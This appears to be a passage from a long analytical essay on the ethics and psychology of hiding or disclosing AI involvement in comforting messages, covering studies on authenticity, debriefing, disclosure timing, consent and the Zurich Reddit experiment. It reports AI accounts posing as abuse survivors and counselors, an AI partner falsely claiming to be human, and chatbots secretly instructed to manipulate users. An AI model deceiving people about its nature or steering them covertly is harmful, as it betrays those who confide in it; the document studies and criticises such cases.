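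Khadpe and colleagues think effort is part of the reason. Putting a feeling into words takes effort, so doing it unaided suggests a strong feeling. But effort may not be the whole explanation. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), a study of creative work, found that work made with AI help still scored lower on authenticity after controlling for perceived effort. More than half of the gap was statistically associated with "symbolic love", the sense that a work carries its maker's passion and attachment. A card or an apology could lose value in the same way, but the study did not test messages of comfort.

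Using AI can be a sign of effort. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study, a participant named Kelly discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to communicate with her. "I almost wanted to cry," Kelly said, because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her. Most participants saw a partner's or friend's use of AI as a sign that the person took the relationship seriously, though a few called it a shortcut or perfunctory. All the participants had used AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them more forgiving. Kelly's mother had asked for guidance, whereas Avery's boyfriend had asked for a finished apology.

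### Surprise and betrayal

Dorigoni and Giardino also suggest that recipients react to a violated expectation, in which case the loss depends on what the recipient had assumed. Few people would be upset to learn that Roberta hadn't written the printed verse in a shop-bought card, because nobody expects her to have written it. Aaron's wife was neither surprised nor hurt that ChatGPT had written his apology.

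One experiment weakly supports this. Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, had 985 people read personal stories, some by humans and some by ChatGPT. Participants then rated how their empathy would change if AI had written all the stories, from 1 (a lot less) to 4 (a lot more). Those who had known who or what wrote each story while reading averaged 2.14 and 2.18 in two versions of the study, compared with 1.82 and 1.88 for those who had not. Readers who had not been expecting AI therefore predicted a larger loss of empathy. However, these readers were feeling sympathy for a narrator, whereas Avery was receiving it, and people are often poor at predicting their own reactions.

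Betrayal, unlike surprise, requires someone who owed the recipient honesty. Roberta owed the participants in the card experiment nothing, and none of them had confided in her. Their ratings fell sharply anyway, so a large loss doesn't require betrayal. Anna might well have reacted more strongly than they did.

Hope, whose therapist sent her an AI-drafted message about her dog, described feeling betrayed. A young person interviewed for *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, a study of supportive messages for people at risk of suicide, expected to feel something similar. The interviewee compared being tricked by an AI to finding a cardboard cutout in place of a person: "even the person that's supposed to be there isn't really there". This loss differs from doubting a friend's sincerity, because the recipient may conclude that they were alone when they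 thought they had company.

Research on placebos suggests that people mind being deceived less if the treatment helped. In *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients*, patients rated scenarios in which they received a placebo either openly or without knowing it. When the placebo was hidden, they rated the deception 5.4 out of 10 on average if their pain improved and 7.7 if it stayed the same. An open placebo that helped scored only 3.5, so improvement didn't fully make up for the secrecy. Even when the hidden placebo worked, patients rated its negative effect on their mood at 4.9 out of 10. By analogy, a recipient could be glad of the comfort and still upset to learn that an AI was involved.

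### Does the relief disappear too?

Ratings of a card's authenticity concern what the card means, not whether Anna would stop feeling better. The discovery can't change the fact that Avery was content for a few minutes, but it could affect how she felt afterwards and what she thought her earlier relief was based on.

Studies of debriefing offer an analogy, because they examine what remains after a false belief is corrected. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), researchers gave students false scores on the unfamiliar task of distinguishing genuine suicide notes from fake ones. They then explained that they had assigned the scores at random, in advance. Many students still thought they were good or bad at the task. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how such impressions persist, mostly removed them.

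Feelings can also persist after the information that caused them is corrected. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, taught people pleasant or unpleasant English meanings for Chinese characters and then told them that the meanings were wrong. Participants still liked or disliked the characters accordingly. In a further study, the feeling did change when the correction had the opposite emotional charge. If comfort works like this, neutral news ("ChatGPT helped with that") might leave much of it in place, while news that feels like a betrayal might destroy it. The comparison is loose, since liking a written character is much simpler than feeling comforted.

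The closest parallel concerns hurt rather than comfort. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, Miketta and Friese (2024) had students play a computer ball game with two other players, who in one condition soon stopped throwing them the ball. The researchers then explained that the other players did not exist and that a computer had run a script. Every student confirmed understanding this, but the excluded students were still in a worse mood than the included ones. Across two studies with 177 students, the gap in positive mood was the same size with or without this debriefing (d = 0.65). In an online follow-up, typically about 11 hours later, the excluded students still reported more negative feelings about the game.

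These students were hurt by people who did not exist, and learning the truth did little to help. Comfort from a person who did not exist might also last after the truth is known, though bad feelings may be more persistent than good ones. Miketta and Friese also cite evidence that exclusion hurts people who know from the start that they are playing with a computer. If so, the hurt did not depend entirely on the false belief, and we should not expect correcting that belief to remove it. The same may be true of some comfort, since many people feel heard by replies they know an AI wrote. People who learn the source later have no obvious reason to lose that part of the comfort.

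Debriefing has worked better in other studies. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led 52% of participants to believe in an event that had not happened. Only 6.8% still believed in it immediately after the debriefing, and 8% did three days later. *Debriefing works* followed people for a week after a study of fake news stories and found that they no longer believed most of the false memories they still had. These studies suggest that Avery would have little trouble accepting that ChatGPT wrote the apology. Because they measured beliefs about events rather than mood, they don't show whether her feelings would change too.

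A clinical trial provides more direct evidence about whether lasting benefits depend on the source. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, assigned 176 people to a nine-week online therapy program with written feedback from either a human therapist or an AI whose drafts a psychologist checked. The researchers told about half of the participants the wrong source. What people were told had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on their bond with whoever gave the feedback. If patients improve about as much whichever source they believe the feedback came from, learning the truth later should not undo the improvement.

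The trial is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Many participants doubted what the researchers had told them. Those told that a human wrote the feedback rated its source at only 46.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Only about half provided symptom scores at the end. People who received feedback did no better than a smaller group who followed the program without any, so there may have been little benefit to lose.

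Hlynsson and colleagues offered to reveal the source to everyone after treatment. About 20% wanted to know, but the researchers do not report how these people reacted. Dorigoni and Giardino asked about positive and negative emotions after revealing the source, but do not report the answers. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report people's mood or coping after they learned that an AI had comforted them.

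## Is late disclosure worse than early disclosure?

People who rated Roberta's card thought much less of it once they learned that ChatGPT had written it, but they might have thought just as little of it if they had known from the start. To show that the delay itself does damage, researchers need to compare the ratings of people who learned the source afterwards with those of people who knew it all along (R − A). No published experiment appears to have made this comparison with people who were seeking comfort. The closest large test concerns public health advice.

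### The public health experiment

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The posts covered antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had made them.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group saw no mention of AI, and another was told that the CDC had not used it. A third group saw each post labeled "edited by AI", and a fourth saw each labeled "generated by AI". The last group saw unlabeled posts and learned only after the fourth post that the CDC had been using AI for messages like these. Participants rated each post's credibility and answered two factual questions about it as they went along. They rated the CDC itself at the end, after the last group had seen the notice.

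Up-front disclosure lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, from an average of about 6.2. The label's wording made no significant difference, although Avery thought it mattered a good deal whether ChatGPT had edited an apology or written it. Up-front disclosure barely changed the CDC's trustworthiness (−0.01 points), but late disclosure lowered it by 0.51. The gap of 0.50 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 0.7) is about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect.

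The paper also reports that disclosure lowered trustworthiness by 0.18 points. This figure combines the two groups with labels and the group that learned late, so it does not isolate the effect of telling people up front. If the groups were about equal in size, their changes of −0.01, −0.01 and −0.51 average −0.18, so nearly all of the loss comes from late disclosure. The reported fall of 0.19 points in the CDC's perceived expertise combines the same three groups. Long and colleagues do not break it down, so it is unclear how much up-front disclosure contributed.

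They also misstate the effect on learning when they write that people who saw an AI label knew 17% less of the content. The statistical model gives a coefficient of −0.19 on the log-odds scale. Since e^−0.19 is about 0.83, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 17% lower. Participants answered 6.32 of the eight questions correctly on average, or 79%, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1. Reducing these by 17% gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76%. The loss is therefore roughly three percentage points, or about a quarter of one question.

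Long and colleagues conclude that communicators must either undermine their message by disclosing AI use or undermine themselves by hiding it. But participants in the late group rated the posts only before they saw the notice. Afterwards they may have come to doubt the posts as well as the CDC, in which case late disclosure would have undermined both. They had at least learned something from the posts by then, much as Avery had already had a few minutes of comfort.

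### What else the late notice changed

The notice said that recent news reports had found the CDC using AI, and that the agency had decided not to disclose this. The labels appeared to come from the CDC itself and gave no hint of concealment. The notice therefore differed from the labels in timing, source and what it implied about the CDC's intentions, and any of these could account for the half-point drop. The experiment compares up-front disclosure with exposure by the press, and it doesn't show how people would react to an agency that voluntarily disclosed its AI use later.

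The notice was probably also harder to miss than a badge on a post, and participants saw it just before they rated the CDC. Some of the difference may have come from the notice's prominence and timing rather than from anything the CDC had done.

An experiment could separate the three main explanations by changing one thing at a time. Participants would describe a minor personal problem and receive an AI-drafted message from another person. The researchers would then assign them to one of four groups.

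| Group | When the recipient learns | Who tells them | What the sender had intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told first | Before reading | The sender | To tell them at the start |
| Told later | After reading | The sender | To tell them afterwards |
| Confession | After reading | The sender | To hide it |
| Exposure | After reading | Someone else | To hide it |

Comparing "told first" with "told later" would show the effect of timing. Comparing "told later" with "confession" would show how much the intention to hide matters, and comparing "confession" with "exposure" would show whether it matters who tells. The last comparison would not fully isolate that effect, because a sender who confesses has also had a change of heart, and recipients may give credit for that.

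Participants should rate the sender, the message and their own mood at the end and the next day, when they would all have known about the AI for about the same length of time. A fifth group, told about the AI only in the debriefing, would show how the message affects people who believe a human wrote it.

Such a study would have to be large. If the half-point effect in Long and colleagues' experiment divided evenly among timing, teller and intent, each would account for about 0.17 points on a measure with a standard deviation of 1.43. Researchers would need roughly 1,150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. People may react more strongly to a personal message than to a post about strep throat, in which case a smaller sample would be enough.

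### Studies of more emotional writing

Some experiments use writing closer to emotional support but lack either the readers told early or the readers told late. Nakano and colleagues found that disclosing AI involvement generally made readers think the writer less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. Ratings fell most for social and interpersonal writing, and readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. But the experiment tested only late disclosure, with no readers who knew from the start. Each person also rated four texts in turn, so after the first they had reason to expect AI to come up again.

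Shen and colleagues told some readers in advance that ChatGPT had written the personal story they were about to read. Knowing this lowered empathy with the narrator from 3.83 to about 3.6 on a five-point scale when the system picked the story from a collection (d = 0.27), and from 4.30 to 4.02 when ChatGPT wrote the story to match the reader's own experience (d = 0.40). Readers who had not known the source predicted a larger loss than those who had, but on a different scale, so their predictions can't be compared with these measured losses. The data are from June 2023, when far fewer people were used to reading AI text.

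The week-long study by Gressel and colleagues had no group that knew about the AI from the start. Participants learned about the AI and the scam research in the same debriefing message, which also mentioned over $4 billion in reported American losses. A participant who felt uneasy afterwards could have been reacting to the AI or to having been the target of a scammer's methods.

### Admission and exposure

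Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on what happens when people admit to using AI at work (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output.

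Trust fell further when others exposed a person's use of AI than when the person admitted it. Schilke told Ober that being exposed by a third party is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". He and Reimann write in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that quiet use of AI can lead to the steepest fall in trust if others uncover it. Neither article gives the size of the extra loss. Someone exposed by others has also kept quiet until then, so this finding, like Long and colleagues', does not separate the effect of concealment from the effect of who reveals it.

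An outright lie may add to the damage. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, had 401 Americans imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company that claimed either to use AI or not to. A few months later in the story, the customer fell ill, received less coverage than expected and learned whether the company had used AI to calculate it. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how cheated, betrayed and lied to they felt, and how strongly they believed the company had meant to exploit them. The table gives the averages.

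| | Company had used AI | Company had not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI | 5.06 | 5.20 |
| Said it did not use AI | 5.51 | 4.37 |

Participants felt most betrayed by the company that used AI but denied it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare it with the company that truthfully said it didn't use AI, and find a large difference of 1.14 points (d = 0.85). The company that used AI and said so is a better comparison for judging disclosure, and there the difference is 0.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.8 implied by the reported figures. The remaining 0.69 points separate the two honest companies, so participants seem to have minded the AI at least as much as the lie. The lie also made little difference to how likely they said they were to renew the policy, which they rated at 1.95 out of 7 after the lie and 2.04 after honest use.

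All four versions ended with a disappointing payout, which explains why betrayal was high in each. A comforting message later revealed to be AI-drafted would have given the recipient something good first. The insurer also made a false statement, whereas Avery's boyfriend only let her assume the words were his. Gressel and colleagues' AI partner is more like the insurer, because it claimed to be typing between work projects when a participant voiced a suspicion.

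In Long and colleagues' experiment, saying that the CDC had not used AI did not make the posts significantly more credible than not mentioning AI. A sender who falsely denies using AI may therefore gain little while people believe the denial, and lose more once they find out.

Many real cases fall between admission and exposure. Avery, Hope and Clarke, for example, learned at least part of the truth by asking. The experiments on trust do not show whether people treat an honest answer under questioning more like admission or exposure.

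### Learning the truth during a conversation

Disclosure can also come partway through a conversation, and one experiment tested this with a different secret. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask an AI for advice on a topic such as managing money. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that the researchers had instructed it to steer them toward something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by tags on the replies that used a manipulative tactic. The others learned of the hidden aim only in the debriefing.

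Before the debriefing, participants who had seen the notice had moved 3.3 points toward the belief the AI was promoting, on a scale from 0 to 100, while the others had moved 15.3 points. This is good evidence that a warning during the conversation protects people, but it doesn't compare earlier disclosure with later disclosure, because the others did not yet know. Smith and colleagues did not measure the belief again after telling them, so it is unclear how much of the 15.3-point shift the debriefing undid.

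Everyone rated the advice again once both groups knew the truth. People who had learned it during the chat still rated the advice lower than those who learned it afterwards on all five questions, including how accurate and helpful it was (d = 0.34 to 0.51). The late group had formed a favorable impression first, and the debriefing may not have removed all of it, which would fit the older research on false test scores and other corrected beliefs. But the comparison is uneven, because the early group had seen a tutorial, repeated tags and a summary of the AI's tactics, while the late group read one explanation.

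This seems to conflict with the CDC experiment, where people who learned late ended up with the worse opinion. However, Smith and colleagues' participants were judging the advice, while Long and colleagues' were judging the institution responsible for it. Late disclosure may damage trust in the sender more but preserve more of the good impression the words made. If so, its effect on an emotional exchange would depend on whether the recipient valued the words or the person behind them. Avery wanted to know that her boyfriend was sorry, so she had more to lose from the damage to trust than someone who had asked a stranger for practical advice.

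A good impression that survives disclosure is not always good for the recipient. In Smith and colleagues' study, recipients kept a higher opinion of advice that the AI had given for a harmful purpose.

Up-front disclosure also depends on the recipient noticing it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim before a chat made it less persuasive. When participants were asked at the end what they had seen, 97.8% of those shown a plain AI label remembered it, compared with 79.1% for the notice about the chatbot's aim. A recipient who misses a notice may learn the truth later and feel deceived, even though the sender disclosed it up front.

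People also remember notices that never appeared. In the same experiment, 29.5% of participants who had seen no AI label reported seeing one. Nearly all of them had realized that they were talking to a chatbot, so they may have inferred that there had been a label. If Koko had asked its users months later whether they had seen the notice about Koko Bot, their answers would have been weak evidence of whether they had.

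### Does it pay the sender to keep quiet?

Businesses studied the timing of disclosure before language models could write convincing sympathy letters. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analyzed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received highly structured sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers did, but telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

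Other customers learned about the bot only after the conversation or after they had bought something, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019). Luo and colleagues concluded that late disclosure could reduce the loss. For sales this is almost inevitable, since disclosure after a purchase can't prevent it. Sales figures also don't measure whether those customers trusted the company afterwards. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots and people's familiarity with them have changed so much.

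Telling people up front can do much less harm than this, and sometimes too little to detect. In the first study of *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, one player received a single message from another. The message came with a disclosure that the writer had used AI, a disclosure that the writer had not, or no disclosure. Neither the objective nor the subjective measure of trust differed significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.068 and p = 0.681).

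A sender who cares only about reputation could weigh the small, certain loss from disclosing up front against the larger loss that follows if the recipient finds out later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that up-front disclosure lowers the recipient's trust by 0.2 points and discovery lowers it by 0.5. If the chance of discovery is p, keeping quiet lowers trust by 0.5 × p on average. This equals the loss from up-front disclosure when p = 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. The sender does better on average by keeping quiet if the chance of discovery is below 40%, and by disclosing if it is above.

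The break-even chance depends heavily on the first number. Using Long and colleagues' estimates for trust in the CDC, it is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%, which would favor telling in almost any realistic case. But the margin of error around the 0.01 allows a loss of up to about 0.17 points, which would raise the break-even chance to a third.

The chance of discovery also grows with the number of messages. Suppose each AI-drafted message has a 5% chance of revealing that an AI was involved, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten messages reveals it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In this example, if more than ten messages are likely to follow, the sender would do better to disclose at the start, provided that a single disclosure would settle the matter. Someone who has already kept quiet for months must instead choose between confessing and hoping that nobody notices. The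 experiments provide no estimate of how much an unprompted confession would harm the sender, so even the sender's side of that calculation is mostly guesswork.

The calculation leaves out the recipient's interests except where they affect the sender's reputation, so it treats an undiscovered deception as harmless. If Avery had not reread her boyfriend's apology, he would have lost nothing by this measure, but she would still have lost some privacy. The calculation also favors better concealment. A therapist who deletes the stray line at the top of a message is less likely to be discovered, which makes keeping quiet look wiser even though the client is no better off.

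Recipients also make decisions before a late disclosure reaches them. Someone who knows from the start that an AI is involved can confide less, look for a human or carry on anyway. Whether the sender owes them that choice is a moral question, and the chance of discovery doesn't settle it. Recipients can also be influenced before they find out. In Smith and colleagues' study, participants who had not yet learned of the hidden aim moved 12 points further toward the belief the AI was promoting.

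## Can consent be given after the fact?

Aaron's wife found out that ChatGPT had drafted his apology, and the couple later laughed about it. She might well have agreed if he had asked first. If her reaction counts as late permission, it might seem that a partner, therapist or researcher may also use an AI secretly and seek approval afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether approval can apply retroactively. Research ethicists have had to take a practical position, because some studies deliberately deceive participants and explain later.

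### What valid consent needs

Consent here means waiving a right. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the right not to be cut, so the surgeon may do something that would otherwise be an assault. Ethicists generally hold that such consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it and is free to refuse.

Consent requires understanding and the freedom to refuse, as well as information. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes a hypothetical patient, Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and whose doctor carefully explains an early-stage vaccine trial. He has time to ask questions and happily agrees, but he has misunderstood what he is joining. Distressed Koko users arguably lacked the freedom to refuse, because they could only read an AI-drafted reply or ignore it.

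A false belief about who is listening defeats consent more directly, because people decide what to reveal partly by who will hear it. Someone who tells an online friend a secret has agreed to let that friend know it. If the friend is an AI partner, the secret has instead gone to a company without the person being asked.

Many kind messages need no consent. Roberta could send Anna a card without asking, and Avery's boyfriend was free to apologize. In *Deception and Consent*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty separates whether a deception is wrong from whether it makes an act nonconsensual. The boyfriend's apology may have been dishonest without violating Avery's consent, but he arguably did need her permission to paste her private message into ChatGPT. Consent matters most in therapy, research and intimate conversation, where people have a right to decide who treats them, studies them or hears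 their secrets.

### Which deceptions matter?

Dougherty begins with Ana Margarita Martinez, who thought she had married a fellow Cuban dissident. Her husband disappeared from their Florida home and turned up on television in Havana as a government spy. She sued Cuba, arguing in part that she had not validly consented to sex with him because she would have refused if she had known. Cuba did not contest the case, so she won millions of dollars without any opposing lawyer testing the argument.

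Dougherty describes two approaches to such cases. On a duty-first approach, valid consent depends on whether the person who received it broke a duty, such as a duty to disclose a risk. On an awareness-first approach, it depends on whether the person giving consent knew what they needed to know, however any ignorance came about. The two can lead to different conclusions when a user misreads a reasonably clear notice, as some of Koko's users may have done. The duty-first approach treats the consent as valid because the service met its duty. On the awareness-first approach, the user may not have consented, although the service is less to blame than if it had lied.

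Both approaches still have to specify which facts matter. Anglo-American law has traditionally separated lies about the nature of an act from lies about the reasons for agreeing to it. Disguising a sexual act as a medical procedure is a lie about the act, while pretending to want a long relationship is a lie about the reasons. Critics reply that the answer depends on how much detail the description of the act includes, and the same problem arises with hidden AI. The AI is a background fact if the recipient agreed to "a conversation about my divorce", but if they agreed to "a conversation with someone who has been through a divorce", they didn't have the conversation they agreed to.

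Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, offers a stricter test, under which deception invalidates consent whenever it conceals a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have led this particular person to refuse. A hidden AI would then invalidate the consent of a client who wants only a human therapist, but not of one who doesn't care. In practice the test favors asking, because the therapist usually can't otherwise tell which kind of client they have.

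Many people find this too strict. *Not What I Agreed To* points out that some lies told to get someone into bed seem far worse than others, even if the person would have refused in every case had they known the truth. In *Consent and deception*, Jubb (2017) objects that Dougherty's position extends to every kind of consent, which is troubling because deception does so much to smooth social relations. A guest may accept dinner only because she doesn't know that she bores her host, but this hardly violates her consent.

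Some less demanding tests lie in between. Under one, a fact counts for more if it would put the person off in nearly all circumstances than if it would matter only occasionally. Another is based on what people expect. Impersonation may be more serious than lying about income partly because it is rarer and so less expected. By that standard, secret AI drafting would matter less as it became more common, which is uncomfortable because people who hid their use of AI would gradually be excusing each other.

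### Approval after the event

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who overrule a child are betting that the child will later see they were right. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) develops this into a general claim that consent given afterwards can make an act permissible.

For Chwang, consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and people can take this attitude before or after the act. By this definition, Aaron's wife did consent. Chwang distinguishes such consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad that it happened and still demand compensation for your belongings. Similarly, a client who told her therapist "your message helped, but you should have told me" would be grateful without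 consenting.

The usual objection to consent after the fact is that a right should protect people at the time of the act. If a thief's victim later says "keep it", the thief still took the thing without permission. Dougherty (2014) gives a case in which the later approval is practically certain. Bethany had told a neighbor he could cross her lawn, but she withdraws the offer because she wrongly blames him for her missing garden gnome. He has proof of who took it, so he knows she will later say it would have been fine for him to cross, but it would still be wrong for him to cross today.

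Critics also complain that later consent depends on luck, since the person might be struck by lightning before giving it. Chwang answers that we can judge an act by what actually happens or by what the person acting could reasonably expect, and that earlier consent faces the same difficulty, since a surgeon may have been misled into thinking a patient agreed.

This answers the complaint about luck but gives later approval little role. If Aaron's reasonable expectation made his apology permissible, it was permissible before his wife said anything. If only her actual approval counts, he couldn't have known whether the apology was permissible when he sent it. More plausibly, later approval can end a complaint without showing that the act was permissible at the time.

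Chwang also considers the objection that later consent would license mind control, since an intervention could produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. An emotional exchange can influence approval in a similar but milder way. Someone who has grown attached to an AI partner over several months may say they don't mind the deception because they can't bear to lose the partner.

### Planned deception in research

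The 2017 version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if a study has significant prospective value and there is no feasible, effective way to do it without deception. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and they must let participants withdraw their data.

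The Common Rule, which governs research on people that US federal agencies conduct or fund, allows review boards to waive consent. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, which roughly means the risks of daily life.
- The waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
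- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- Participants receive further information afterwards whenever appropriate.

The current rule adds a condition for studies that use identifiable private information. Explaining afterwards is therefore only one of several requirements. A board has to judge the others before the study begins, and a good debriefing doesn't make an overly risky study acceptable.

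Researchers can also ask people in advance for permission to deceive them. The federal regulations exempt some brief and harmless experiments from most requirements. If such an experiment involves deception, participants must first have been told that they would be unaware of its nature or purposes, or misled about them, and have agreed to join anyway. People can therefore refuse to be deceived, even though they aren't told what the deception is.

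Warnings can be quite general. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) disclosed in its consent statement that information in the study might not be accurate. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and those it persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before they left.

A debriefing gives people the truth, someone to question and, in some studies, control over their data, but it can be very short. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) was followed by an optional, paid debriefing that explained how an AI writing assistant had shifted participants' opinions. The 1,469 people who completed it took a median of 109 seconds.

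A debriefing cannot restore the chance to refuse. Participants cannot take back what they confided or recover the hours they spent. If they let researchers keep their data, they give real consent, but only to its later analysis and publication. Their control over the data is also limited. The APA code allows participants to withdraw their data after deception, but guidance from the US Office for Human Research Protections generally allows researchers to keep data they collected before a participant left a study.

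### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich researchers who posted on r/ChangeMyView planned from the start to tell people afterwards. The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

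The researchers posted from November 2024 to March 2025. The moderators' announcement, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), describes AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care abroad. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify the comments after the moderators released them, and found a first-person claim to some identity in 657 of 1,532 (42.9%).

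For some comments, the researchers had a second AI model guess the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were answering from that person's posts, then tailored the comment to those guesses. They falsely told this model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", in instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators say that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting the ethics committee again.

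Counts of the comments differ. The moderators counted about 1,700 and The Decoder reported 1,783, while the released archive has 1,532 from 33 accounts, perhaps because some comments had disappeared by then. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers said they had started 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, which must be their combined rate, since 1,700 comments over four months is about 14 a day.

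### How the forum found out

The researchers first messaged the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, according to Jaidka and Ahmed. They asked to "debrief" the forum, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025). The moderators filed a complaint with the university and waited for its answer before telling anyone, so users learned of the experiment only on April 26, 40 days after the first message.

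The moderators listed the 13 accounts that were still active and left their comments up, so that users could check whether they had argued with one. The list omitted accounts that Reddit had already removed. If these were mostly the 21 hidden accounts, few people would have seen their comments. Neither the moderators' announcement nor the university's published statements mention an offer to let users withdraw their data.

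The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that the committee had no legal authority to prevent publication, and promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. The researchers had at first refused the moderators' request not to publish, but then decided against publication. Users got something close to a collective withdrawal of their data, but only after a public outcry.

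### Would asking have spoiled the study?

The researchers apologized for any disruption but defended the experiment. They wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people who have consented to a persuasion study don't behave like people who meet a malicious bot without warning. They also said they had checked every comment for harm, and that the ethics committee had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical". The last claim is compatible with the committee's advice to inform participants "as much as possible", which allows some secrecy. But the committee also advised full compliance with the platform's rules, and the forum bans undisclosed AI.

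The defence is partly right, since a warning changes how people read. But other studies show that researchers can ask for consent and still conceal a good deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited people to use a chatbot and told them that they might see persuasive information. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants' knowledge of the study may have weakened the effect. Participants also knew they were using a chatbot, unlike the people on Reddit. Gressel and colleagues' week-long study came closer to the Reddit setting because its participants, although they had agreed to take part, did not know that one of their partners was an AI.

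Even if asking for consent would have spoiled this study, that would not have made the study permissible. The Common Rule doesn't bind a Swiss university, but its conditions for waiving consent are a useful test. The researchers could plausibly argue that the study was impracticable with consent, and they did offer information afterwards. The other two conditions are harder to meet. The university called the risks minimal, but people who had survived abuse may have read invented accounts of it and answered them sincerely. And a forum that bans undisclosed AI gives its members some right to expect that they are talking to people. Sen and colleagues compare such experiments to medical trials that deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. Those trials ask for consent, although they too address urgent questions.

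The researchers could also have asked the moderators on the forum's behalf, but the moderators say they would have declined. A commenter on Retraction Watch's first article argued that expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking. The commenter also cited the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that when secrecy is necessary, people can at least consent to the type of secret. Researchers could have asked users whether they would accept undisclosed tests at some point in the coming year.

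According to The Atlantic, users called the experiment "violating", "shameful" and "infuriating". One of the moderators, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated, though he also thought the researchers "were well-meaning". The people who comment on such a post may be angrier than the forum's other members, and some users may not have minded. But those users can't waive anyone else's rights. Another moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers were "rather surprised" by the negative reaction. If the researchers were counting on later approval, they had little reason to expect it given the forum's rules, so even Chwang's defence would not help them.

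### Why companies face weaker duties

For one week in 2012, Facebook altered some users' News Feeds to test whether seeing happier or sadder posts would change what they wrote. The effect was small. Scholars often compare the Zurich experiment on Reddit to this one, and Casey Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal".

In the United States, the Common Rule usually doesn't apply to a company that pays for its own tests, unless the company has agreed to follow it. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a test meant only to improve one product may not count. A university researcher who replaced human replies with AI ones would normally need a review board's approval, while a company could often make the same change as a product update. Koko's co-founder relied partly on this distinction when he defended the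 GPT-3 test.

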